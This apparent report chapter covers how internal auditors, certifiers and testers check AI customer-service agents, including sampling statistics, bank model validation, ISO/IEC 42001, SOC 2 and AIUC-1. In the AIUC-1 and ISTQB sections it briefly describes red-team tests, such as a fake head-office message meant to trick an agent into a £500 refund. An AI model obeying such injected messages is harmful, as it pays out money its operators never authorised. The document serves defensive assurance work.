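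### Findings and follow-up

In a finding, auditors state what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what resulted or could result. Suppose the retailer requires testers to run the test set before every change. The auditors find 14 changes in the quarter and matching tests for 11. The other three were the vendor's updates to the underlying model, which its contract doesn't require it to announce. The untested versions ran for a total of 19 days and handled about 54,000 conversations.

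That evidence shows only that nobody at the retailer knew whether the agent gave worse answers on those days. A careful auditor reports no more than that, then asks the tester to run the missing tests if the vendor still offers the old versions.

The managers agree to renegotiate the contract, run the test set every night in the meantime, and set a date and a responsible person for each action. Some months later, the auditors can confirm from the signed contract that the vendor now has to give notice of model updates, but they have to wait for the next update to see whether the vendor gives notice and the company then runs the test. If there has been no update, the auditors should keep the finding open, even though the managers have done everything they promised.

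Managers may also decide to accept a risk. Under the Standards, a head of internal audit who thinks the risk is more than the company should accept, and can't resolve the matter with senior managers, must take it to the board.

### What a clean sample leaves open

Auditors commonly test about 25 cases of a control that staff perform many times a day, and up to 60 when they need stronger evidence. The formula for conversation samples with no failures also applies here. If an auditor picks 25 refunds at random and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 60 refunds, the upper limit is 4.9 percent.

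| Refunds examined | Failures found | Highest failure rate compatible with the result | The same rate among 2,000 refunds a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% | 226 |
| 25 | 1 | 17.6% | 352 |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 97 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 153 |

These limits are more tolerable for a control than they look, because a failed control does harm only when there was an error to catch. Suppose staff skip the approval on 11.3 percent of refunds, the worst case after 25 clean items, and 3 percent of the agent's proposals are faulty. If the skips are random, about seven faulty refunds a week go out unreviewed. The auditor's walkthrough and computer match may also rule out a skip rate as high as 11 percent.

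That defence does not apply when the auditor samples the agent's own answers. False policy statements reach the customer without any further check, so a failure rate of 11 percent means that 11 percent of customers got a wrong answer.

Small samples of approved refunds can also make a very weak control look sound, because the agent is usually right even when approvers catch few of its errors. Suppose 3 percent of proposals are faulty and approvers stop only one faulty proposal in seven, roughly the rate at which people stopped the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. About 2.6 percent of the refunds they pay are then wrong. An auditor who recalculates 25 paid refunds has a 52 percent chance of finding no errors, and one who recalculates 60 still has a 21 percent chance.

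An auditor learns far more about the approvers by planting 80 wrong proposals in the queue than by reviewing 80 ordinary refunds, since only two or three of the ordinary ones would contain an error to catch. If staff stop 11 of the 80 planted proposals, their catch rate is probably between 7 and 23 percent, which is too low to call the approvals effective.

### One test of an automated control

Auditors have a shortcut for testing automated controls. If a payment system should block refunds above the price of the order, the auditor tries one such refund, confirms that the system blocks it, and checks the change records. If nobody has altered the rule since the start of the audit period, one successful test is evidence for the whole period, because ordinary software treats the same input the same way.

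That reasoning does not hold for an agent's behaviour. Suppose the retailer has no such rule in its payment system and has only instructed the agent never to refund the same item twice. An agent that obeys 90 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of passing a single test, but only a 7 percent chance of passing 25. An agent that obeys 98 percent of the time would still have a 60 percent chance of passing all 25.

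The change records can also fail, because they list what the retailer's staff changed and omit model updates the vendor makes without notice. An auditor who sees no changes listed may wrongly assume that July's test still applies in September. Logging the model version for each conversation would partly solve this, provided the vendor changes the version number whenever it changes the model.

The auditor has to find out how each control works before choosing a test. For a permission setting or a refund limit in the payment system, one test is enough if there is a reliable change history. For a human approver, the auditor needs a sample of cases, preferably including some with planted errors. A model judge can score the same conversation differently on two occasions, so the auditor should treat it like a human reviewer, even though no person is involved, and ask for its error rates on cases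 with known answers.

Retailers can make audits easier by moving rules out of the agent's instructions and into ordinary software. If the payment system refuses a second refund on the same item, an auditor can verify that rule with a single test. The software also works better than an instruction to the agent.

### Must auditors measure the agent themselves?

An auditor could reply that this asks too much of the profession. Testers and reviewers measure the agent, and auditors examine whether that measurement is sound. They check whether the testers wrote down a threshold before seeing the results, whether reviewers sampled at random, and whether anyone acted on the faults they found. Auditors don't normally repeat all of a department's work, and they have no obvious reason to do so here.

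Auditors have good reasons to check how the company tests its agent rather than measure the agent's errors themselves. Any error rate they measured would be out of date after the next model change, while a finding that nobody tests vendor updates stays useful until someone fixes the problem. The retailer's reviewers read 2,600 conversations in a quarter, and the auditors couldn't match that without hiring a second review team. Auditors who take over the measurement also can't judge it independently.

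An auditor who only confirms that each control ran can approve one that doesn't work. For example, the automatic gate on the coffee-ordering agent missed every defect in one batch, but an auditor checking the gate would still have found a complete record of its results. Reading a few dozen conversations from that batch would probably have raised doubts.

So auditors need to repeat a small part of the measurement to find out how good the checkers are. At the retailer, rescoring 60 conversations at six minutes each takes six hours. The auditors can also slip 20 conversations with known faults into the reviewers' weekly sample. If the reviewers find 12, their true detection rate could be between about 36 and 81 percent. That range is wide but excludes the 90 percent a manager may have assumed when reporting the agent's error rate to the board.

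The division of labour also depends on somebody independent doing the full measurement. At the retailer, the testers may report to the manager who wants to launch the agent, and the conversation reviewers may report to the head of customer service. If the auditors don't measure the agent, every figure the board sees comes from people whose work is being judged.

### Model validation in banks

Banks have long dealt with this problem in their statistical models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, issued joint guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused models. The guidance called for validation by people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have enough knowledge and standing to force changes. Many banks placed these validators in the second line,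 in a team separate from the model's builders and internal audit.

Validation under the 2011 guidance has three parts. The validators assess whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. They monitor whether it still works as intended after release, for instance by comparing its results with another model's. They also compare its predictions with what later happened, which bankers call back-testing. If a credit model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of default, the bank should expect about 20 defaults. If borrowers default independently, 35 defaults would be more than three standard deviations too high and strong evidence against the model. But many borrowers default together in a recession, so the validators would have to consider that explanation before blaming the model.

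The guidance also covered models that banks buy. A bank that couldn't inspect a vendor's code still had to validate the model by asking the vendor for its test results and checking how the model performed on the bank's own customers. Internal auditors had to judge whether this whole system was rigorous, without duplicating the validators' work. The auditors' reply is therefore a good one in a bank, because another independent team has already measured the model.

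Agents fit this scheme poorly. The 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A system that produces fraud scores clearly meets that definition. An agent that reads a complaint and sends a payment produces words and actions, so one bank might list it as a model for validation while another does not. Supervisors revise their guidance, so a bank needs to check whether the current text covers language models and agents before it relies on either interpretation.

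A bank that did validate an agent would have trouble with each part of the method. Its validators could assess the permissions, instructions and approval steps, but they would know little about how the underlying model was trained. They could compare the agent with another one by giving both the same cases. Back-testing would need correct answers. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid a loan, but an agent's work doesn't automatically produce correct answers, so experts would have to decide a sample of cases again. Complaints and disputed payments might arrive only after the bank had replaced the model, which nearly half of the respondents in Marshall's survey said their companies had done within a year.

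The retailer can copy the basic arrangement with little effort. Someone from the risk team, or from a part of the business with no stake in the launch, could write 50 test cases that the agent's builders never see and run them before release. These would show whether the agent does much worse on new cases than on the ones its builders have been using for months, though 50 cases are too few to measure the error rate precisely.

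In *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, Xiao (2026) reports that risk managers warn the United States is replacing bank supervisors with internal auditors, which could compromise independence. If they are right, a weak internal audit of a bank's AI agent matters more, because an outside examiner is less likely to notice what the audit missed.

### How much auditing companies do

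The most detailed recent evidence is Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2027*, which surveyed 797 heads of internal audit and senior auditors in the UK and the rest of Europe in March and April 2026. It asked them about 16 kinds of risk and ranked the answers. The table shows four of the 16, with 1 as the highest rank.

| Risk | Importance as a risk | Maturity of risk management | Audit time and effort | Adequacy of audit coverage | Growth in audit coverage |
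|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and data security | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Digital disruption, new technologies and AI | 2 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Financial, liquidity and insolvency | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Fraud, bribery and crime | 13 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Auditors consider digital disruption the second most important risk but spend more time on fraud, which they rank thirteenth. This may be partly because companies have less in place to audit for digital disruption. Their risk management was least mature in this area, averaging 2.87 out of 5, where 2 means that a company has structures but little beyond the mechanics of a process, and 3 means that it coordinates the work across the organisation. An auditor can quickly test an existing refund limit, for example, but if the company has never set one, the auditor first has to persuade managers that it needs one.

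Digital disruption ranks first for growth in coverage, which suggests that auditors know about the gap, but they may still be too comfortable with it. Respondents rated their confidence that their coverage was proportionate to each risk on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was above the midpoint for all 16 risks, including digital disruption.

These ranks are only indirect evidence about agents. The category includes system failures and new competitors as well as AI, so a review of a failed till upgrade would count towards it. A risk could also rise several places in the ranking while auditors spent barely more time on it.

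Surveys outside Europe have produced similar results. IIA's *New report reveals geopolitical uncertainty and digital disruption risks on the rise* covers the previous edition of the Risk in Focus study, which surveyed more than 4,000 audit leaders worldwide. Forty-eight percent placed digital disruption among their organisation's top five risks, and 32 percent among their top five audit priorities. For the 2026/2027 edition, IIA's *Risk in Focus Identifies the World’s 5 Highest Risks* reports that the fastest-changing risks still have some of the weakest governance and the lowest audit coverage.

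Auditors have limited time to catch up. According to the IIA's *Internal audit is being asked to do more with less*, a survey from late 2025, cybersecurity and IT together take about 20 percent of audit effort in most sectors. An audit of an agent has to share that time with audits of passwords, backups and payment systems, unless the head of audit takes time from other work.

*AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 90 percent of internal audit functions use AI and 77 percent include AI assessments in their audit plans. The 77 percent is much higher than the coverage in the other surveys, but the results are compatible because a plan records what auditors intend to do, and an assessment might be a full engagement like the retailer's or a two-hour discussion of the company's AI policy.

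Auditors can make a risk a priority without fully covering it, as cybersecurity shows. IIA South Africa's *Cyber leads Africa’s risk agenda, but audit coverage still trails exposure* (2026) reports that 67 percent of 816 audit leaders in 34 African countries and locations named cybersecurity as a top audit priority, but fewer than a quarter said they had full audit coverage of it. Auditors have had decades to learn how to audit passwords and networks, so their coverage of AI agents is probably no more complete.

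Companies are also more confident about passing an audit than their descriptions of their own governance justify. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* cites a survey by Schellman, a firm that sells compliance audits. Of the respondents, who all work on AI governance, 74 percent believed that their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today, but only 27 percent described their governance programme as fully mature. Sixty-five percent said that their organisation had had an AI-related incident or near miss in the past two years. A company without a mature programme could still pass an audit with modest criteria, but probably not all of the 74 percent had tested whether theirs could pass.

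### Errors that auditors found

There is some evidence that internal audits catch AI errors, though often late. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) presents a survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. Twenty-six percent of the executives, about 220 people, said that internal audits had detected AI errors that had reached outside audiences or board members.

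Press reports disagree about what the executives said. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, writes that the audits caught the mistakes before they reached anyone on the board or outside the company, which would make the result a success for internal audit. But according to Workiva's own announcement, the errors had already got through when the auditors found them. Accounting Today and FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* agree with the announcement.

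The survey covers AI output in general, mainly its use in company reports, so it doesn't measure mistakes by agents. Workiva sells reporting and audit software and benefits if executives worry about errors in AI output. The answers also depend on how thoroughly companies checked. An executive would truthfully report no detected errors whether auditors had examined the output thoroughly and found it sound or had never examined it.

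For the same reason, the number of AI errors in an audit report is a poor measure of how well the agent works. If the retailer's auditors report three wrong refunds this year and none last year, the board should first ask whether the auditors checked refunds last year.

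## Certificates for agents and for the companies that run them

Internal auditors report to their own company's board, so a retailer that buys an agent will rarely see what the vendor's auditors found. The retailer can instead ask for a certificate or a report from an outside assessor. How much it learns about the agent depends on what the assessor examined.

| What the assessor examines | Example | What the assessor does | What a good result shows |
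|---|---|---|---|
| A management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | Reads policies and risk assessments, interviews staff and samples records | The company has an orderly way of managing AI and follows it |
| A set of controls | SOC 2 | Tests particular controls over a system that the company has described | Those controls existed on a given date, or worked over a given period |
| A product's behaviour | The technical tests in AIUC-1 | Sends the agent difficult or hostile requests and records its responses | The version tested coped with the requests it received |

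Take the false promise of a 60-day return. Someone assessing the management system might notice that nobody had ever listed false policy answers as a risk. An auditor of controls might find that an employee changed the policy page without approval. Only an assessor who puts questions to the agent, and has the right policy to hand, would see the wrong answer itself. (Testers and auditors can earn certificates too, but those concern a person's training.)

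### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. The company must define which activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy, assess risks and the effects on people outside the company, run internal audits and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out.

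The online guide *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (shashankvaidya99, 2026) describes the two stages of the audit. In stage 1 the assessor reads the company's documents and decides whether it is ready. In stage 2 the assessor checks that people follow the documents. At the retailer, the assessor might pick the service agent and ask for its risk assessment, its test results, the name of whoever approved the release and proof that reviewers read their weekly sample. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. The assessor returns after about 12 and 24 months to check part of the system, especially any AI added since stage 2, and may make an extra visit after an incident.

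A company can pass all this with a poor agent, because it chooses its own test methods and thresholds. Suppose the retailer decides that 85 percent of refund proposals must be right, its testers record a score of 86 percent, and a manager signs the release form. The assessor would find a threshold, a score that met it and an approval, but the agent would still make 280 faulty proposals a week. The assessor does not have to interact with the agent at all. A company that only buys agents might justify leaving out some of the controls on development and testing, which could leave few test results to inspect.

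The company also chooses the scope of the certification. A retailer could have the team that forecasts demand for coats certified and leave out customer service. The scope appears on the certificate but usually not beside the logo on the company's website.

An audit of this kind is better at finding neglect. An assessor who compared the retailer's changes with its test records would notice the three vendor updates that nobody tested, just as the internal auditors did. But Sensiba, an accounting firm that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, acknowledges that the standard does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. The point is correct, although Sensiba also sells AIUC-1 audits and gains if companies decide they need both.

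### Who checks the certifiers

The value of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends partly on the firm that issued it, so the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells companies to look for an accredited certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for firms that certify management systems. It requires competent auditors, separates the certification decision from the audit, and bars certifiers from consulting on management systems they certify. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifying AI management systems, mainly on what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit must take.

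National accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow such rules. In the United States, ANAB publishes the names of applicants and invites comments on them. Sensiba says that ANAB examined its certification policies and procedures and reviewed its audit process before accrediting it in 2025. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the standards body BSI, in November 2025 (ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 2025).

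The accreditor examines the certifier, and the certifier examines the company, but only the company has any duty to examine the agent. Stricter accreditation should make it harder for a company to pass with missing records, but it would not affect the retailer's 85 percent threshold.

### SOC 2 reports and the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme

A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls over its information systems. The accountant judges the controls against the Trust Services Criteria of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Vendors often call the report a certificate, although it is an opinion that may include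 exceptions.

Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company being examined chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A type 2 report on security could give the retailer good evidence that a vendor restricted its agent's access to customer records for a whole year. Like the internal auditors' cybersecurity rules, that would help with a leaked address but not with the 60-day promise. Processing integrity is more relevant to wrong refunds because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. But even when a report includes it, the accountant tests the controls over processing and doesn't have to run a few hundred refund requests.

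The report also contains the company's own description of the system, so the retailer should check that the agent appears in it. The criteria for both parts are under revision. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments on the new criteria, and *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) covers a separate proposal on how companies describe their systems.

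The Cloud Security Alliance builds on these existing audits. It says its STAR programme offers a certification that combines ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, with the Alliance's own list of cloud controls, and an attestation that adds the same list to a SOC 2 report. For AI, it has a separate AI Controls Matrix, with guidelines for auditing each kind of company involved.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines are useful because they set different checks for deployers and vendors. At a company that uses AI, auditors look at how it assesses its suppliers, how it controls configuration, user training and incident logs, and whether past audit findings led it to request changes from the supplier. At a vendor, they check whether existing assurance reports included AI risks, look for records of red teaming by independent specialists, and confirm that an independent audit takes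 place at least every 12 months. An auditor who follows the guidelines will know whether somebody attacked the agent, but the retailer has to read the red team's report to learn whether the agent withstood the attack.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a standard for individual agents, and its certification includes tests of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 and updates it every quarter. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million to build insurance, audit and certification for agents, with an Anthropic co-founder among the investors. Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026) reported that it had raised $40 million by September 2026. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative of one small company.

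The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six domains. AIUC attached the full text to its *Response to Consultation*, filed with the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data by task and user role |
| Security | 10 | Prevent the agent from acting beyond its authorised scope |
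| Safety | 12 | Test internally before releasing significant changes |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name someone to approve each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyber attacks |

AIUC's filing describes five of the requirements as optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring the agent across risk categories, letting users intervene in real time, running a quality management system, and documenting how the system works. A vendor can therefore earn the certificate without sampling its agent's live answers or having a person review the risky ones.

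Within each requirement, the standard also separates controls that a company should have from optional ones. The optional controls include human approval for sensitive actions, logs of an agent's full chain of steps (including tool results and approvals), and safeguards that reveal whether someone has altered a log. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that oversight should rely on records of this kind and not on a model's account of its own reasoning. AIUC's standard expects vendors to log activity and track tool calls, but an auditor trying to reconstruct one £60 refund may need the optional records.

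Some examples in the text are looser than a retailer would want. Under one control, the company defines which changes need formal approval, and the examples include a new model, a major change to the instructions, and anything that shifts test scores by 10 percent. A vendor that adopted the 10 percent threshold could make a small edit without formal approval even if it lowered the retailer's score from 94 to 90 percent.

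For both requirements in the Society domain, the main control is a set of test results from the model's developer. One set covers cyber attacks, and the other covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The vendor has to obtain the results but doesn't have to repeat the tests.

### The technical tests

Six requirements call for tests at least every three months. They cover hostile inputs, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's intended subject, risks the company has defined, invented answers, and tool calls. For tool calls, outside testers try to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, open restricted information or make decisions beyond its scope. With a retail agent, a tester might paste in a fake message from head office ordering a £500 refund, then check whether the agent called the payment tool.

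The standard does not specify a number of test scenarios, and published counts differ. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, cites thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) puts the number above 5,000, while Aguardic reports that the software company UiPath was tested against more than 2,000. The counts may differ because testers selected the scenarios that applied to UiPath's products, or because the set of scenarios has grown. Mindgard, which sells security testing, also points out that the total includes many variants of the same attack. For a retailer, 200 attempts to obtain another customer's address would be a more useful test than thousands of attacks designed for an agent that writes code.

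More seriously, the standard sets no numerical pass mark. An agent that resisted 99 percent of 5,000 attacks would still have failed to resist 50, and a reader can't tell from the standard whether it would pass. In the filing, AIUC says that the assessor's report should record the acceptance criteria and that the company using the agent should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That is sensible if the buyer has the report, but the badge alone doesn't show how well the agent performed.

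The retailer could not work out the agent's error rate even from a perfect score. The upper limit of 3/n for a sample with no failures applies to random samples of ordinary work, but testers choose these scenarios because they are hard or hostile. An agent could resist every attack and still misread a simple question about a coat.

*AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a vendor of customer service agents, says a certificate lasts 12 months as long as quarterly testing continues. In the 13 weeks between tests, the retailer's agent would handle about 260,000 conversations. If the vendor changed the model in week two, only the vendor's internal tests and the retailer's own would check the new version until the next quarterly test. Mindgard says AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for an agent that fails a quarterly test.

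### How AIUC and the audit firms divide the work

According to AIUC's filing, outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. The auditors mostly examine evidence about the company. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba says auditors must also review live code, configuration and logs, which is a more direct check of the agent than most ISO/IEC 42001 audits make.

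Sensiba lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other audit firms in the scheme. AIUC accredits them itself, whereas a national body accredits ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. Sensiba's accreditation is provisional until a supervised audit is complete.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a four-step certification process that typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps between the vendor's practice and the standard, then help the vendor close them. AIUC then runs the technical tests, and the audit firm carries out the audit. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice.

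AIUC both advises the vendor and tests its agent. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could not do this, because it may not consult for the companies it certifies. There is a good argument for combining the two, since a vendor that fixes a weakness before the test ends up with a safer agent. But a pass becomes less informative, because most vendors that stay in the process will eventually pass. If the early checks resemble the final test, a vendor can also fit its agent to the scenarios without improving it much elsewhere.

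### A certified agent in the retailer's business

Certified vendors sell different kinds of products. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first to earn the certificate, according to Mindgard. UiPath, which automates office work, is also certified. In November 2026 the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to qualify (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The certificate normally covers particular products, so a vendor with one certified agent may sell others that nobody has tested.

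The retailer then changes the product it buys by connecting the agent to its own order database, adding a payment tool and writing instructions about refunds. AIUC doesn't claim that a vendor's certificate covers the modified agent, and it asked the Financial Stability Board to state that such certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a specific use is properly configured and controlled. It also proposed a list of changes that should trigger a reassessment, including new instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, transaction limits and customer groups. The retailer would make most of these changes before any customer used the agent.

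The table compares the retailer's four failures with the requirements most relevant to each.

| Failure | What AIUC-1 asks of the vendor | What the retailer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| False promise of a 60-day return | Safeguards against invented answers, with outside tests every three months | Whether the agent retrieves the current returns policy |
| Wrong refund | Approved tools, transaction limits and tests of tool calls | Whether refunds within the limit have the right amount |
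| Leaked address | Limits on data access and safeguards against leaking personal data | Whether the connection to its own database keeps shoppers' records apart |
| Changed delivery address | Technical limits on the agent's actions, with monitoring | Which permissions its own staff gave the agent |

AIUC's filing uses an unauthorised refund as its main example, and the standard handles that case well. The software allows only approved tools, caps the amounts and logs each call, and a tester tries to break the limits. But an agent can use the right tool within its authority and still get the amount wrong. For example, it might propose a £60 refund when the policy entitles the customer to £40 and the agent's limit is £100. Tests for unauthorised actions would not detect this error, so the retailer has to run its own refund cases.

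The standard does mention a document that would help, a statement of which security duties fall to the vendor and which to the deployer. It is an optional control within an optional requirement, but a retailer can insist on it in the contract.

The retailer should also ask for the full report. Fin advises buyers to check which product the certificate covers, which quarterly version of the standard applied and how the agent performed in the tests. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, suggests also asking which tools, model versions and data flows the assessors examined, and requesting the latest quarterly test results. If the vendor now uses a different model from the one in the report, the results are for a different agent from the one the retailer is buying.

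### Does the insurance make AIUC a stricter tester?

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with credit rating, where an agency earns its fees from the same borrowers it grades. That conflict of interest helped to push ratings too high in the years before the crash of 2008. He also sees risks in letting the vendor choose its auditor and decide what counts as the agent. AIUC proposed a definition of "AI agent" to the Financial Stability Board, but the requirements of AIUC-1 don't define the term.

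AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If AIUC certified a dangerous agent, it would have to deal with any resulting claims, whereas a rating agency earns its fee even if the borrower later defaults. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that the policies cover losses of up to $50 million, so those claims could be large.

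How much AIUC loses when an insured agent fails depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC designs and prices the policies but is not a licensed insurer. The liability falls on a licensed insurer, and Beazley is named as one partner. AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on low losses. Suppose it earns 20 percent on a $100,000 premium, plus a bonus of 5 percent in years with few claims. If the agent causes a $10 million loss, the insurer pays for it and AIUC misses out on a $5,000 bonus. AIUC could also lose the insurer's business, which would be far more damaging, but only after a run of bad results that the insurer blamed on the testing.

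The incentive also depends on vendors buying the insurance, which is a separate product from certification. If AIUC certifies an agent but does not insure it, AIUC faces no claims from that agent, although its reputation might suffer.

For a retailer, the greater weakness is that insurance covers large losses, such as those from an agent that publishes a million customer records. A wrong refund of £20 would probably never become a claim, so an insurer has little reason to care about it. Even if insurance makes AIUC strict about disasters, it gives AIUC hardly any reason to measure the everyday errors that take up most of a conversation reviewer's week.

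Neely goes further, arguing that "the premium becomes the audit" because an insurer has to price the risk of jailbreaks, false answers and data leaks. The premium would be informative if it rose and fell with an agent's test results and buyers could see it. For now, insurers would have to set it largely by judgement, because they have little data on past losses caused by agents.

Data on outcomes could settle much of this argument, but AIUC does not appear to have published how many agents fail its tests or how many claims its policies have paid. There also seems to be no outside study of whether certified agents cause fewer incidents. If 5 percent of uncertified agents caused a serious loss each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need to observe about 900 certified agents and 900 comparable uncertified ones for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the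 difference. Comparable agents would be hard to find, because vendors that seek certification are probably more careful already.

Established institutions increasingly support the scheme. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they present as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, as The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains. A buyer would get evidence about both the vendor's general security and the agent's behaviour, which is better than either alone. But the AICPA now has an interest in the scheme's success, as does the Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1.

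AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could create "correlated false confidence". If hundreds of companies accept the same certificate, a type of attack missing from the test scenarios could succeed against all of them.

### How many companies could pass

In Schellman's 2026 survey, the one Accounting Today cited, 74 percent of enterprises called themselves ready for an AI audit and 27 percent called their own programme fully mature. Schellman's headline says that "only 27% actually are" ready, but no auditor assessed them, so the 47-point difference does not measure how many would fail. Schellman sells ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 audits, and benefits if companies doubt that they are ready.

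Between 13 April and 11 May 2026, the polling firm Researchscape surveyed 525 professionals involved in AI governance, according to Schellman (2026). All worked in the United States, at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in annual revenue. The results are unweighted, and the "AI compliance audit" in the published figures isn't tied to any particular standard.

Other answers in the survey are better evidence of overconfidence. Only 57 percent of respondents said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy. If 74 percent thought they could pass, at least 17 percent of the sample, or about 90 people, expected to pass without such a policy. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI policy, so those people's organisations would probably fail the audit without changes. Only 44 percent had incident response procedures for AI, so by the same arithmetic at least 30 percent expected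 to pass without them.

The survey also found agents in live use at 78 percent of organisations with mature governance and 22 percent of those still developing it. Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026) takes this as a sign that governance helps companies adopt agents faster. It is at least as likely that adoption leads to governance, because a company that already uses agents has more reason to write rules for them. Only 36 percent of respondents said that their boards regularly discussed the risks of AI from other firms, which a retailer takes on when it buys an agent.

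In a survey by Grant Thornton, which also audits against AIUC-1, more than three quarters of senior leaders lacked full confidence that they could pass an AI governance audit. This finding is compatible with Schellman's, though it looks like the opposite, because a manager who thinks the company would probably pass can say yes to Schellman's question and still lack full confidence.

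## Training and credentials of the people who check

Every check depends partly on the skill of the person doing it, whether they work for the retailer or for a certification firm. Testers and auditors can earn personal certificates in AI, but the published syllabuses hardly cover agents.

Some of this training covers testing or auditing AI, and some covers using AI as a tool, which is a different skill. The retailer's tester might use a language model to write 200 test cases from the returns policy, but testing AI means running those cases against the service agent and judging the results. A tester who writes excellent prompts may not know how often to repeat a case, and an auditor can draft reports with AI for a year without learning how to audit an agent.

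### Software testers

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) writes syllabuses for testers' exams. It offers separate certificates for testing AI and for testing with generative AI, and candidates for either need its general Foundation Level certificate first.

*Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current requirements for testing AI. ISTQB released it in April 2026 to replace a 2021 version, and the additions include generative AI. According to ISTQB, candidates can still take the English exam on the old version until 21 April 2027. A retailer that hires a certified tester should therefore ask which version the tester studied.

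An accredited course on the new syllabus lasts at least 19.5 hours. Machine learning takes up 6.25 of those hours, and testing the data that goes into a model takes another three, so the retailer's tester would spend nearly half the course on subjects that matter most to firms that train models. The chapter that includes language models takes 3.25 hours, and the syllabus mentions agentic AI in only one sentence, in the introduction.

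Parts of the course would still be useful to the retailer. Candidates must know how to red-team a system, which involves assembling a varied team, giving it a safe copy of the system, provoking failures and turning them into test data. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues suggest conversations of 15 to 20 turns, which might catch an agent that refuses a refund four times and grants it on the fifth request. They concentrate on harmful output, such as private data or dangerous advice, so the retailer's tester would have to add harmful actions, such as issuing a £500 refund in response to a fake message from head office.

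Candidates also learn about shadow testing, in which a new model handles the same requests as the current one without affecting customers. They study "concept drift" too, where the right answer to the same question changes, for example because a company cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30.

The course is weaker on the statistics an agent test needs. In one example, a company wants to measure a system's accuracy to within 4 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If it assumes nothing about the true accuracy, the number of cases is:

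n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.04² = 600.25, rounded up to 601

With a target of 98 percent, the system must then pass at least 589 of the 601. A system that passed exactly 589 would have a true accuracy between about 96.5 and 99 percent, so the result would not prove that it meets the target. The syllabus also includes the rule that 299 cases without a failure support a claim of 99 percent reliability. But candidates do not have to do any of these calculations in the exam.

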